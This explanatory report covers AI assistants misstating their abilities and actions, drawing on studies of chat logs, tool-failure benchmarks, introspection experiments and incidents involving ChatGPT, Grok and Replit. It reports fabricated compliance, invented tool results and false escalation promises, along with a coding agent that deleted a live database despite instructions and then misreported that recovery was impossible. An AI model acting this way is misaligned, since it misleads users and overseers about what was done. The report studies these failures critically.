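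People also rated answers marked as high-confidence more accurate than those marked as low-confidence (3.77 versus 3.62 on a five-point scale). The researchers had assigned the confidence levels without regard to whether the answers were right, yet these levels affected the ratings almost exactly as much as correctness did.

Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust, while correctness had a very large one (*d* = 1.94). Real users often don't find out whether an answer is correct. The source icons were also only part of an image, so participants had no sources to open.

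Steyvers and colleagues' results look more encouraging because their confidence wording carried real information. Li and Aral highlighted uncertain passages in orange and, in some answers, confident passages in green. Trust fell by 0.16 points on their seven-point scale, and it fell even when green was present. Lower trust isn't necessarily an improvement unless it falls more for wrong answers than for right ones.

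### Greetings, first-person phrasing and the look of the page

When a chatbot uses "I", it can seem to have done things that a passive description would not attribute to it. Kereopa-Yorke compared the interfaces of several assistants and found quite different design choices. Google's Bard, later renamed Gemini, displayed "I'm Bard, your creative and helpful collaborator", while ChatGPT displayed only "What can I help with?". Gemini also included a user's name in its greeting. A name in a greeting shows that the deployment has received one piece of account information, but it isn't evidence that the model can read the user's email.

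The same comparison found that later interfaces gave warnings much less space than an earlier version of ChatGPT's opening page, which had a whole column headed "Limitations". This is a useful record of designers' choices, but it doesn't measure what users believed, so it can't show that a greeting or a missing warning misled anyone.

The general appearance of a chatbot may have little influence on what people expect of it. In an online experiment published in 2024, 45 people looked at 26 screenshots of a chatbot, each showing a different request but no answer. They rated how likely the chatbot was to give correct information or do what the user wanted. One group saw a plain design like ChatGPT's, another saw white text on black like a programmer's terminal, and the third saw handwriting on lined paper.

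Expectations were much the same for all three designs. Two comparisons between the terminal and the notepad reached statistical significance, one about common-sense reasoning and the other about the chatbot explaining itself. With so many comparisons, one or two would probably do so by chance. This was a weak test because each group had only about 15 people and participants didn't find the terminal design noticeably more technical than the others.

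In the ratings for individual requests, participants had high expectations for factual questions, including who the current US president was. A model without search may get that wrong after an election. They had the lowest expectations for opening files on the user's computer and remembering earlier conversations. Many assistants have since gained memory features, so someone who still has those low expectations could underestimate what an assistant can access.

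### The case for links that open

A link can mislead people who don't follow it, as it did some of Copilot's users, but they can follow it to check the answer against the source. The other signs don't provide a way to check by themselves. A customer can't open a "Searching" message to see what the assistant found, and asking the assistant whether it is sure only produces more text from the same model.

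Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who checked the sources got better at judging when to rely on an AI system, though they still sometimes relied on it too much. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each answer and clicked slightly more, but this modest extra attention didn't lead them to notice the faulty links.

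In a study of real conversations, Biswas and Lin found that 28.7% of relevant user replies asked for support or disputed the answer. Relative to simply carrying on, both reactions were more common after answers with a web address. The links may have helped users find problems, or they may have appeared more often in answers to contentious questions, and the records don't show which users opened them.

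Better links might encourage more checking. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted to see the exact passage behind a claim so they wouldn't have to search a whole page. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matched individual claims in answers about academic papers to the evidence for them. The 26 participants trusted the model less than when they used an ordinary interface (*d* = 0.44), but they relied on its answers about as much, and some had little time to edit their work.

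If a customer asked whether a refund had been approved, the most useful link would go to their own order page. If the assistant replied "yes" and the page showed "refused", the customer could discover the mistake in one click, whether or not the assistant had looked at the order.

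## False statements about what the assistant has read or done

A user of WildChat, a free chat page that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, asked the assistant for a reminder to call someone in two days. O'Brien and colleagues quote the assistant as replying, "Alright! I have set a reminder", and it went on to promise the reminder for 2 p.m. The page gave the model no calendar and no way to contact anyone later, so a user who relied on the reply could easily have missed the call.

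Fabricated compliance is a reply that presents a task as done when the assistant did not or could not do it. The claim to have done the work is false even if the answer is right. For example, a user might ask a model that cannot run code to run a line that adds two and two. If the model replies "I ran it and the output is 4", it gives the correct output but falsely reports having run the code.

A language model generates text that is likely to follow its input. In the writing it learned from, "I've checked your order" often follows "Please check my order", usually because somebody had checked. The model can generate the same reply without checking anything. When a model has tools, an action happens only if the model generates a correctly formatted tool call and the software carries it out. The model generates the sentence reporting the action separately, and can do so without making the call.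 Further training doesn't necessarily fix this. O'Brien and colleagues cite research in which training models on people's ratings made their answers more convincing but no more correct.

### Requests for abilities the assistant lacked

O'Brien and colleagues looked for mistaken expectations in 11,429 English-language WildChat conversations involving the programming language Python. Language models screened the conversations, and the researchers read every one the models flagged. After they removed duplicates and conversations in other languages, 754 remained. In 450 of these, the user's prompt assumed the assistant had at least one ability that it lacked.

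| What the prompt presupposed | Example | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages or other online sources | "look at this website" | 221 |
| Calculating like a calculator | "compute the integral of x^(-1/3) from 0 to 27" | 85 |
| Running code | "can you run the above code and test if it works" | 84 |
| Producing images, sound or other non-text output | "draw a picture for function gauss(0,1)" | 62 |
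| Remembering earlier conversations | "do you remember our last convo?" | 8 |
| Using the user's own computer | "copy the code to my clipboard" | 7 |
| Knowing about software newer than its training data | "update to the latest versions" | 6 |
| Obeying a command to wipe the conversation | "clear" | 5 |

The counts add up to 478 because some conversations belong in more than one category. Calculation is on the list because a model without tools predicts the answer to a sum instead of computing it. The prediction is often right, but not always. One user gave the assistant eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The reply contained a Python script and its supposed output, two sets of numbers that did add up to 389. But one set included a 6 and the other a 14, and neither was among the user's numbers.

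The researchers found five kinds of reply.

- Refusal. Asked to read a web page, the assistant replied that it could not browse the internet.
- An answer with a caveat. Asked for code that used the latest version of a library, it gave the date when its training data ended and then supplied the code anyway.
- A different task. Asked to multiply a very large number by 9,206, it wrote a script for the user to run.
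- Fabricated compliance. Asked to look at a web page, it listed "key points from the linked website" that described a different method from the one on the page.
- An attempt that didn't mention the limitation. Asked for the Earth's effective temperature, it worked through the physics and arrived at 0.6 kelvin, just above absolute zero. The usual answer is about 255 kelvin. The user went on to the next problem.

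O'Brien and colleagues counted only refusals, although a conversation could contain several kinds of reply, and found at least one refusal in 138 of the 450 conversations (30.7%). The true figure is probably higher, because their software searched for phrases such as "I cannot" and would have missed more indirect admissions. The other 69.3% also include caveats and harmless substitutions, so that figure is not a rate of fabrication. Some refusals were misleading. The assistant told one user who wanted data from a website that collecting it would be unethical and against OpenAI's policies, when the actual obstacle was that the assistant had no web access.

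### Why people kept asking it to read web pages

The assistant refused some kinds of request much more often than others. O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether people repeated a kind of request in another conversation, using scrambled internet addresses to tell users apart.

| Presupposed ability | Conversations with a refusal | Users who tried again in another conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading online sources | 25.3% | 18% |
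| Calculating | 25.9% | 9% |
| Running code | 35.7% | 10% |
| Producing images or other non-text output | 62.9% | 0% |

When an assistant produces only text, a false claim to have read a web page is much harder to detect than a false claim to have drawn a picture. The assistant sometimes gave links to images that didn't exist, but the user could see that there was no picture. A plausible summary of a web page looks the same whether or not the model received the page. The 26 users who asked the assistant to read online sources in more than one conversation accounted for nearly half of all such conversations.

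This suggests that people correct a false belief about access when they can see the failure, but the logs can't prove it. Users who asked for a picture and didn't get one may have left, while those who got an invented summary had more reason to come back. The researchers also left out requests for a chart if the user seemed happy with code for drawing one. That rule makes refusals look more common for images than they were.

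Fabrication can also send users looking for the fault in the wrong place. One user gave the assistant a link to a weather dataset and asked for a program to analyse it. The assistant couldn't open the file, so it guessed the column names. When the program failed, the assistant told the user to check that the dataset had loaded correctly and contained those columns.

Some users caught the assistant making false statements. In a chess-style game, one user asked it to call a random function to choose the rook's moves, and it replied, "The random function returned the number 3". After several more questions, it admitted that its numbers were "purely hypothetical examples". Others asked it directly what it could do, but this was no more reliable because it sometimes claimed abilities it lacked. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest listing a product's abilities outside the conversation, for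 example on a specification sheet.

The logs date from April 2023 to May 2024 and come from older models that had no tools. Many assistants can now search the web and run code, so some of these requests would no longer be mistakes. The 450 conversations make up about 4% of those screened, which is a minimum because the screening may have missed others. The figure covers only programming conversations, on a site whose users probably worked mostly in IT.

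A model that has tools can still invent actions. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2025 report by the research lab Transluce on a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model, which "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests". When users confronted it, the model gave elaborate justifications.

### When a tool fails without reporting an error

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested how Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash responds when it calls a tool and gets nothing it can use. They wrote 1,024 requests for exact values from fictional company systems, such as a bank balance or the number of items in stock. The software forced the model to call the right tool, which always returned something unusable. A larger Gemini model then sorted the replies into four groups.

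If a tool returns garbled characters in place of a bank balance, an honest reply reports that the value was unreadable. A fabrication states a balance such as "$4,182.30", or repeats the garbled characters as if they were the balance. An unfaithful refusal gives a false excuse, such as "I am not able to access account balances", even though the tool exists for that purpose. A hedged reply gives a value but warns that it may be wrong. Sethi and colleagues counted fabrications and unfaithful refusals as dishonest.

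The study's main results cover the 688 requests for information that the tool was designed to supply. The model had an instruction, typical of commercial products, to base its answer on the value the tool returned. It gave dishonest replies to 97 of these requests (14.1%), and all but one of those replies were fabrications. Hedging occurred in only one of the study's 5,111 responses.

Tools usually return a status along with the data, to report whether the call worked. The results depended heavily on that status.

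| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | Error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | Error | 0.0% |
| Data cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| No data | OK | 8.1% |
| Data without the field requested | OK | 14.0% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | OK | 18.6% |
| Garbled value | OK | 23.3% |
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | OK | 45.3% |

The model passed on errors that the tool reported. Problems arose when the tool reported success and the model had to work out from the data that something was wrong. The often-quoted 45.3% applies only to redacted values, and the average for all six kinds of unreported failure was 18.8%.

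Even the 45.3% figure may overstate the danger to users, because it counts repeating an unusable value as fabrication. Customers will probably realise that something has gone wrong if their balance is given as "[REDACTED]", but not if it is given as "$4,182.30". The published results don't separate invented values from repeated ones.

A total failure of the shop assistant's live link to the order database may be safer than a partial one. If the database times out and reports an error, the assistant will probably tell the customer. If a privacy filter blanks out the refund status but the database still reports success, the assistant is more likely to give an unfounded answer. Sethi and colleagues suggest converting unreported failures into reported ones before the data reaches the model. Their results imply this should help, but they haven't tested it.

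### Giving the model a way to report failure

In a test of revised instructions, the model had to write a line before answering that gave the retrieval status as "OK" or "FAILED", and to choose "FAILED" whenever the tool hadn't returned a usable value. Dishonest replies fell from 14.1% (97) to 0.87% (6). Compared with the original instructions, 92 replies improved and one got worse.

Telling the model to verify the tool's output helped less. Dishonesty fell to 4.5% when that instruction replaced the one about relying on the tool, and to 6.5% when the model had both. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the important change is naming a state in which the model can report failure instead of answering. The original instructions described only what to do with a value, so the model had no alternative to producing one. The order of the text probably matters too. Once the model has written "FAILED",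 that word is part of its input, and an account of the failure is a more likely continuation than a bank balance.

The label may not explain all of the improvement, because the new instruction also listed the kinds of failure to look for, including redacted and unreadable values, which were among those in the test. The tools in the benchmark always failed, so a model that wrote "FAILED" every time would have got a perfect score. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the instruction also makes the model reject good data.

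The problem also occurs without the researchers' own instructions. With no instruction about tool output, the model was dishonest 10.2% of the time. With the standard instructions from CrewAI, a toolkit for building AI agents, the rate was 24.7%, although the procedure was slightly different. None of the nine toolkits that Sethi and colleagues examined included instructions for what the model should do when a tool failed. Adding the status line to CrewAI's instructions cut dishonesty from 28.3% to 6.1% on the half of the test held back for checking.

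The main results come from one model, which newer ones have surpassed, and humans checked only 30 of the automatic labels. Three other models showed the same broad pattern, with more fabrication among the smaller ones.

### When the tool never runs

Sethi and colleagues forced every tool call, but in ordinary use a model may never make the call. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 mostly older models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Models reported tool results they had not obtained in between 0% of tasks (GPT-4o) and 42.5% (Hermes 3, an open model), with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 38.5%. These are minimum figures because the automatic check missed about a third of the cases that an AI judge flagged.

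The surrounding software was part of the cause. A model was supposed to write a line beginning "Action:" to request a tool, wait for the result, and then write "Final Answer:". But the software didn't stop the model after the action line, so the model could write both lines at once. When it did, the software took the final answer and ended the task without running the tool. A model could therefore request an appointment and say it was booked in the same output, when no booking had been made. Writing both lines at once accounted for 462 of the 469 cases in which one of the commercial models completed a task without a tool call.

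The same model can behave differently in different software. One version of Qwen 2.5 called tools in 61% of tasks with Gurram's software and in 93.5% with the model's own built-in format for tool calls. A deployer therefore can't assume that a model that reports its actions accurately in one product will do so as reliably in another.

Reading the answers isn't a dependable way to find these failures. Three people judged 100 of the results using descriptions of the tasks rather than the tools' actual output. In eight cases, a majority accepted an answer as correct although no tool had run. A simple automatic score was worse. It rated Gemini 2.0 Flash correct on 63.4% of tasks, while a check of the tool calls and the data behind each answer gave 5.6%.

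Sometimes the software works but the model doesn't use the tool. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave two models small tables in which one important entry was missing. The instructions said that a missing entry meant "unknown, not false", and a single tool call would have revealed it. In 33 of 512 replies, Qwen3-32B gave a definite answer that the evidence didn't support. Google's Gemma 4 called the tool all 512 times and never made this mistake.

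Bronder then replayed those 33 cases. Qwen withdrew its answer every time the tool supplied evidence against it, but never when the tool's reply contained no useful information. In a separate experiment, 11 of 21 unsupported answers happened to be right, so a user who checked only whether the answers were correct would have missed more than half of them. These were artificial puzzles, and the replies didn't necessarily claim that the assistant had checked anything, but a user who knew about its lookup tool could easily have assumed that it had.

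### Allan Brooks's reports to OpenAI

In May 2025 ChatGPT made false claims of this kind to a man in serious distress. Allan Brooks, who owned a small business in Canada, had spent about three weeks and 300 hours in a conversation with it that convinced him he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. He came to believe the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him break free of the delusion.

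Brooks then asked ChatGPT to tell OpenAI what had happened. It replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". It later claimed to have sent the company several "critical flags" and promised that people there would review the conversation as a "high-severity incident".

Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years and was a safety researcher there, studied the full conversation. He understood that ChatGPT didn't have this ability, but found the claims so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether it had been added. The company confirmed that it had not. If a former employee had to ask, an ordinary user was unlikely to be able to tell from the chat. Futurism reports that when Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT gave him another claim of its own, that the conversation had automatically triggered an internal flag.

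OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the product responds to people in distress. Its confirmation to Adler concerned what the chatbot could do, so it doesn't settle whether an automatic system had separately flagged Brooks's messages.

Brooks is suing OpenAI. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* quotes the same false reports at greater length. It also says OpenAI later confirmed that users could not trigger a human review through ChatGPT, but it cites Adler for this, so it isn't an independent source. It alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic", knowing that some users would suffer psychosis. A court would have to decide whether that is true. The false reports don't prove it, because a model can generate a claim that it has escalated a conversation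 without anyone having designed it to deceive.

The complaint seems to infer too much from ChatGPT's words. After Brooks challenged it, ChatGPT listed the effects on his life, such as skipped meals and calls to security agencies. The complaint says this indicates that "the product and OpenAI were aware" of these effects. But the model could have drawn the list from the conversation and its stored memories, so the list doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI had read them. The complaint also presents ChatGPT's apology as an admission, although a model's explanation of its own behavior can be unreliable.

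Brooks also emailed OpenAI's support team, and according to the complaint it took several emails before a person replied. That agent acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". Adler told Nolan that the company's responses were largely generic or misdirected, with advice on personalisation settings. People who believed ChatGPT's promise of a human review might not have written to anyone else.

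### How often do assistants misstate their abilities?

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Brooks and others helped the researchers find participants. Most of the conversations for which they could identify the model were with GPT-4o.

One of their 28 labels covers messages in which a chatbot misrepresents its abilities, for instance by implying "access, actions, or commitments it cannot plausibly have". ChatGPT's promise to escalate Brooks's conversation would fit this label. Every participant received messages in which the chatbot misrepresented either its abilities or its sentience. Conversations tended to continue longer after a message with the abilities label. Such claims may have kept people talking, or they may have been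 more common in conversations that were already absorbing.

The study doesn't give a reliable rate for false claims about abilities. A language model applied the labels, and its labels for these claims barely matched those of human readers. Their agreement was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The human readers' agreement with one another was only 0.45. The participants had also come forward because they had been harmed, so even a perfect count wouldn't apply to users in general.

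Part of the difficulty may be that nobody can judge these claims from the words alone. The readers saw each message with the three before it, but not a list of the product's features at the time. "I'll remember that" is true if a memory feature is on and false if it is off. Whether a claim about escalation is true can also depend on the product's features. Moore and colleagues note that in August 2025 OpenAI described plans to send some conversations for human review when a user indicates a risk of physical harm.

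Sethi and colleagues had a similar problem with requests for information that a tool wasn't designed to supply. Their AI judge marked some refusals as false excuses, but a human annotator checked ten of those refusals and found no false excuses. To measure how often assistants misstate what they have done, researchers would need each conversation's tool-call records and settings.

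## What an assistant knows about itself and its maker

ChatGPT's false promise to escalate Allan Brooks's conversation was easier to believe because ChatGPT is OpenAI's own product. People may assume that an assistant knows why it acted and what the company has decided because it belongs to the company and calls itself "I". That would be a reasonable assumption about an employee, who remembers doing the work and hears news from colleagues.

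One user described acting on similar reasoning in a post on OpenAI's forum, *A Story of a Gullible User Who Tried to Contact OpenAI Staff*. ChatGPT had praised the user's unusual questions, then told them they had made a critical discovery in the system and should report it to OpenAI's headquarters. The user, who claimed "zero IT literacy", did so. They seem to have assumed that ChatGPT could tell what OpenAI didn't already know, though we can't tell from one post how common that assumption is.

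Neither who owns an assistant nor its use of the word "I" implies that it has access to its own workings or its maker's decisions.

### Grok on its own suspension

On 11 August 2025 the social network X suspended the account of Grok, a chatbot that answers questions in public posts there. Both X and Grok's maker, xAI, belong to Elon Musk. Users said the account was back in less than half an hour, and they then asked Grok what had happened. Gizmodo (2025) and the Indian fact-checking site BOOM collected its answers.

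| Grok's reply | Reason for the suspension |
|---|---|
| A post in English | Inappropriate posts, which xAI had since removed |
| Another, in users' screenshots | Grok had accused Israel and the US of genocide in Gaza |
| Another post in English | None: Grok was "fully operational and unsuspended" |
| A post in French | Grok had quoted US homicide figures by race, and many users had reported it |
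| A post in Portuguese | Perhaps bugs or mass reports |

Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended", according to AFP's report *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims*. Musk had an interest in playing the matter down, and X gave no official explanation, so outsiders can't tell which of the reasons, if any, was right. But Grok's answers varied widely between users, which supports Musk's second remark, because access to X's record of the decision should have made them more consistent.

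Grok gave AFP's reporter a fuller account, saying that a July update had loosened its filters and that xAI was "constantly fiddling with my settings". A model could have generated this from months of press coverage of Grok's troubles, even though it reads like a leak from inside the company. In May, xAI had blamed an "unauthorized modification" after Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. When the AI expert David Caswell asked Grok who might have modified its system prompt, it named Musk as the "most likely" culprit. Any newspaper reader could have made the same guess, but it may have seemed more credible coming from Musk's own chatbot.

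In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Grok could repeat the instruction because it was in the model's input, but the explanation of how it got there came from a person, xAI's chief engineer (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

### Replit's agent and the deleted database

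In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent. He had told it to make no changes, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. When asked, the agent called this "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had panicked when its queries returned nothing. It also told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which restores an earlier version of a project, would not work. According to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduces, the agent said this was because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data.

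The agent had much better access to the database than Grok had to X's decisions. It could run commands there, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that it had deleted the data. That true admission may have made its false claim more convincing. But an agent can delete records without any information about how its maker backs them up. The news site The Stack quotes a description of the rollback function, apparently from Replit's documentation, that covers "any database changes". If the function already worked that way, the right answer was on a public help page, and the agent either didn't receive it or didn't use it.

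The claim about panic is harder to check because no backup can confirm or refute it. People often write "I panicked" after a mistake like this, so the model could have learned the phrase in training. Lemkin later told Fortune that if he had known more about how AI systems "lie", he would have challenged what the agent told him about the deletion.

Users have more reason to believe an assistant whose whole job is to explain its maker's products. Yet ZDNET reported that OpenAI's support assistant had described a reporting feature that did not exist. Such a mistake is hard to spot because similar features do exist. According to OpenAI, users can report a ChatGPT conversation from the message itself, or through a web form, if the content may break the company's terms or the law. OpenAI also runs an AI phone line that, according to its help page, cannot submit a report, connect a caller to a live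 agent or start an escalation. The page matches O'Brien and colleagues' recommendation to list a product's abilities outside the conversation, but it only helps callers who read it.

### Where an assistant's information about its maker comes from

Assistants offered to the public can learn about their makers in three main ways.

| Source | What it can supply | Why it doesn't show current internal decisions |
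|---|---|---|
| Training text | Old news, blog posts and documents about the company | It ends at a cutoff date, often long before the product's release |
| System prompt | Product names, settings and notices | It contains only what staff chose to write, as of their last edit |
| Retrieved pages | Announcements, help pages and press reports | They are usually public, so a reader could find the same information |

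A model's training text can be too old to cover the model's own launch. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but its reported knowledge cutoff is September 2024, according to *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026). When such a model correctly gives its own name, the name must have come from something other than news from before the cutoff.

The model's input often contains the name. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download, comes with a standard input template. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reproduces the template, which begins by identifying the model as ChatGPT and OpenAI as its maker, then gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2024 and the current date. The model can answer questions about all of these by copying from its input. If someone edited the template to name a different company, the model would probably name that company as its maker instead of OpenAI.

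Staff also have to keep the text up to date. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, describes Fable 5.1 as "the newest model in Anthropic's Claude 5 family". Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, lists Fable 5.2 among the most recent models. Without a new prompt or a web search, Fable 5.1 could have kept describing itself as the newest.

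Anthropic had to do the same for a suspension much longer than Grok's. On 12 June 2026 it withdrew two models to comply with US export controls, and it restored them on 1 July. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the notice that Anthropic added to the system prompt of Claude Opus 5. These events came after the model's training data ended, so "Claude knows about them only from this notice". Claude can therefore report the dates correctly, but it cannot learn from the notice what the company discussed at the time.

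Suppose a company decides to delay its next model from March to June and tells only its staff. The assistant's training text stopped last year, its system prompt lists only current products, and a web search finds an article that gives March as the expected release date. If a user asks when the model is due, the assistant is likely to answer "March" both the day before the decision and the day after. The decision has no way to affect the answer, so the assistant doesn't have access to it. If the company later announces the delay, the assistant could find the announcement through a search, but so could the user. A company could connect an assistant to its internal plans, as some do for their own employees, but it would have little reason to do so for the public.

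### What would count as looking inward

An assistant's knowledge of its own workings raises a different problem, because the relevant events happen inside the model. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a demanding standard, under which a model introspects when it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Its experiments test whether a model can judge its own state better than another model that has the same evidence, an advantage the paper calls privileged self-access.

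Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, compare this with an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who saw the thermometer. They contrast this with hunger, which a person can report without watching their own behaviour, while others have to infer it from what that person does or says.

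Song and colleagues were responding to a looser definition of introspection from Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, who counted any accurate report that the internal state had helped to cause. Comşa and Shanahan's example involved sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. At each step the model scores the possible next words, and software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a word. The software in effect raises the odds between words to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature. If one word is nine times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is 81 times as likely at 0.5 and only three times as likely at 2. High temperatures therefore produce stranger text, because unlikely words are chosen more often.

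### The temperature experiment

In June 2025 Song and colleagues asked four models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, to write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The researchers requested a factual sentence, a "crazy" one or simply a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). They ran each of the nine combinations three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, for a total of 567 trials per model.

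The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, almost regardless of the real setting. Three of the four also answered "high" more often for the imaginary creatures than for elephants. They appeared to be judging how odd the sentence was, which any reader could do.

In a second study, the researchers kept only sentences generated at temperatures of 0.5 or below, or 1.5 or above. They compared a model's judgement of itself with the guesses of other models that saw the same instruction and sentence. The model's self-judgement was no more accurate than the other models' guesses, and neither was better than chance.

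This is good evidence against treating such reports as introspection, but temperature is hard for a model to introspect on. The software applies the setting after the model has calculated its scores, so the words already chosen may be the only trace of it available to the model. A model could fail this test and still be able to report on something that does happen inside it.

Other researchers have found signs of that ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Felix Binder and colleagues gave a model extra training in predicting its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The model predicted its behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. The survey also describes an earlier negative result from Song's group, in which models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities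 no better than other models' probabilities. Because Binder's model was specially trained for the task, its success doesn't show that an ordinary assistant can do the same.

### Adding a concept to a model's activations

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried to create an internal state whose contents the experimenter already knew. Lindsey works at Anthropic and could alter Claude's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. To make a pattern for "all caps", for example, Lindsey took the activations produced by a prompt in capital letters and subtracted those produced by an ordinary prompt. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, a method called concept injection. Lindsey told the model that somebody might have injected a thought and asked whether it noticed one.

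When Lindsey injected the all-caps pattern, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It reported this at the start of its reply, before the injection had affected any words it could have guessed from. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best, but they did this only about 20% of the time, even when the injection was at a suitable depth in the network and a suitable strength.

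Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness:

- The report must be accurate.
- It must depend on the internal state, so that a different state would lead to a different report.
- The influence must be internal, rather than coming from the model reading its own earlier output.
- The model must represent the state as a state of its own, instead of just turning an impulse into words.

The dependence criterion closely resembles the test for access to a refund record. A model can correctly describe itself as a language model without meeting this criterion, because it may have learned that description in training. Lindsey did not directly show that the models met the last criterion.

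Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closest to what users want when they ask an assistant why it did something. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before the word, the model described it as intentional. This second answer evidently drew on internal information about what had come before, not just the visible text. It was also false, since Lindsey had put the word there. A model's explanation of its actions can therefore depend on its internal states and still be wrong.

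The models also added details that nobody could verify, such as that the injected thought was "overly intense". Lindsey warns that these details may be embellishments, that failures of introspection "remain the norm" and that concept injection is unlike anything that happens in ordinary use. Newer models may do better, since the most capable ones did best in these tests.

### The sceptics' re-tests

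*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, May 2026) re-examines two kinds of experiment that seemed to show introspection. In one kind, researchers sort a model's internal states into categories, show the model some examples with their category labels, and ask it to label new ones. If it succeeds, it may have inspected its own states or just found a pattern in the text.

In one of these experiments, a false statement in the prompt, such as that Rome is the capital of France, conflicted with what the model had learned, such as that Paris is. The model had to predict which of three categories described the internal strength of each belief. Singh and colleagues gave the same task to a simple classifier that received only basic representations of two words, for example "France" and "Rome", and not the conflict itself. The classifier was right in 50% to 57% of cases, depending on the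 model and the belief, compared with 42% to 54% for the models themselves. Since the classifier did at least as well without access to the model's internal states, the original results don't show that the models used such access.

Singh and colleagues also questioned concept injection. In Lindsey's design, a model that noticed only that something was unusual would give the same answer as one that detected interference with its activations. They therefore added a "gaslight" condition, which used the prompt to push the model towards a concept without directly altering its activations. Four open models often misreported this as an injection, even when instructed to tell the two apart.

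This weakens the case that those models were monitoring their own states, but it can't show whether Claude does, because outsiders can't alter Claude's activations. Detecting an anomaly inside a network is also a limited form of self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues reply that a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold. Such a program would detect interference reliably, but few people would call that introspection.

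Later work has left the disagreement open. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed models' internal states while keeping the visible text the same, and found components that influenced whether a model reported the change and where it located it. That supports a functional kind of self-monitoring. Aoki and colleagues tested whether models could control their internal states. They told four open models to raise a score while repeating one fixed sentence for up to 50 turns, so only a change in those states could help. The internal measure often drifted upwards, but it did so even when the scores were random. Some effects of the feedback were statistically significant but small and inconsistent.

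The apparent conflict comes partly from different standards. Lindsey asks whether an internal state affects a report in the right way, while Singh and colleagues also want evidence of a separate process that represents the state as such. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) lists results on both sides, including one in which detection still worked when researchers removed the injected pattern before asking about it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that a model can have privileged access to its own states for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but that this access is neither universal nor reliable.

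### Generic and flattering self-descriptions

Users are more likely to ask an assistant what it would do, such as whether it would ever delete files without permission, than to ask about its activations. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can answer such questions, using nine evaluations of behaviours including bias, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. In one, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each school or university subject when a user disagreed. They then asked the model to predict those rates.

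The study covered nine models from six labs, three of them both with and without extra reasoning. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relationship.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model's answer about itself, given its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
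| A different model's prediction from that same record | 0.28 |
| Model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model's answer about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model's direct description of its own behaviour had almost no predictive value. More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself gave no advantage over asking it about AI agents in general. The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance. An outside model made better use of a model's record than the model itself did. On some evaluations, models differed a lot from one another, so each had distinctive behaviour to predict.

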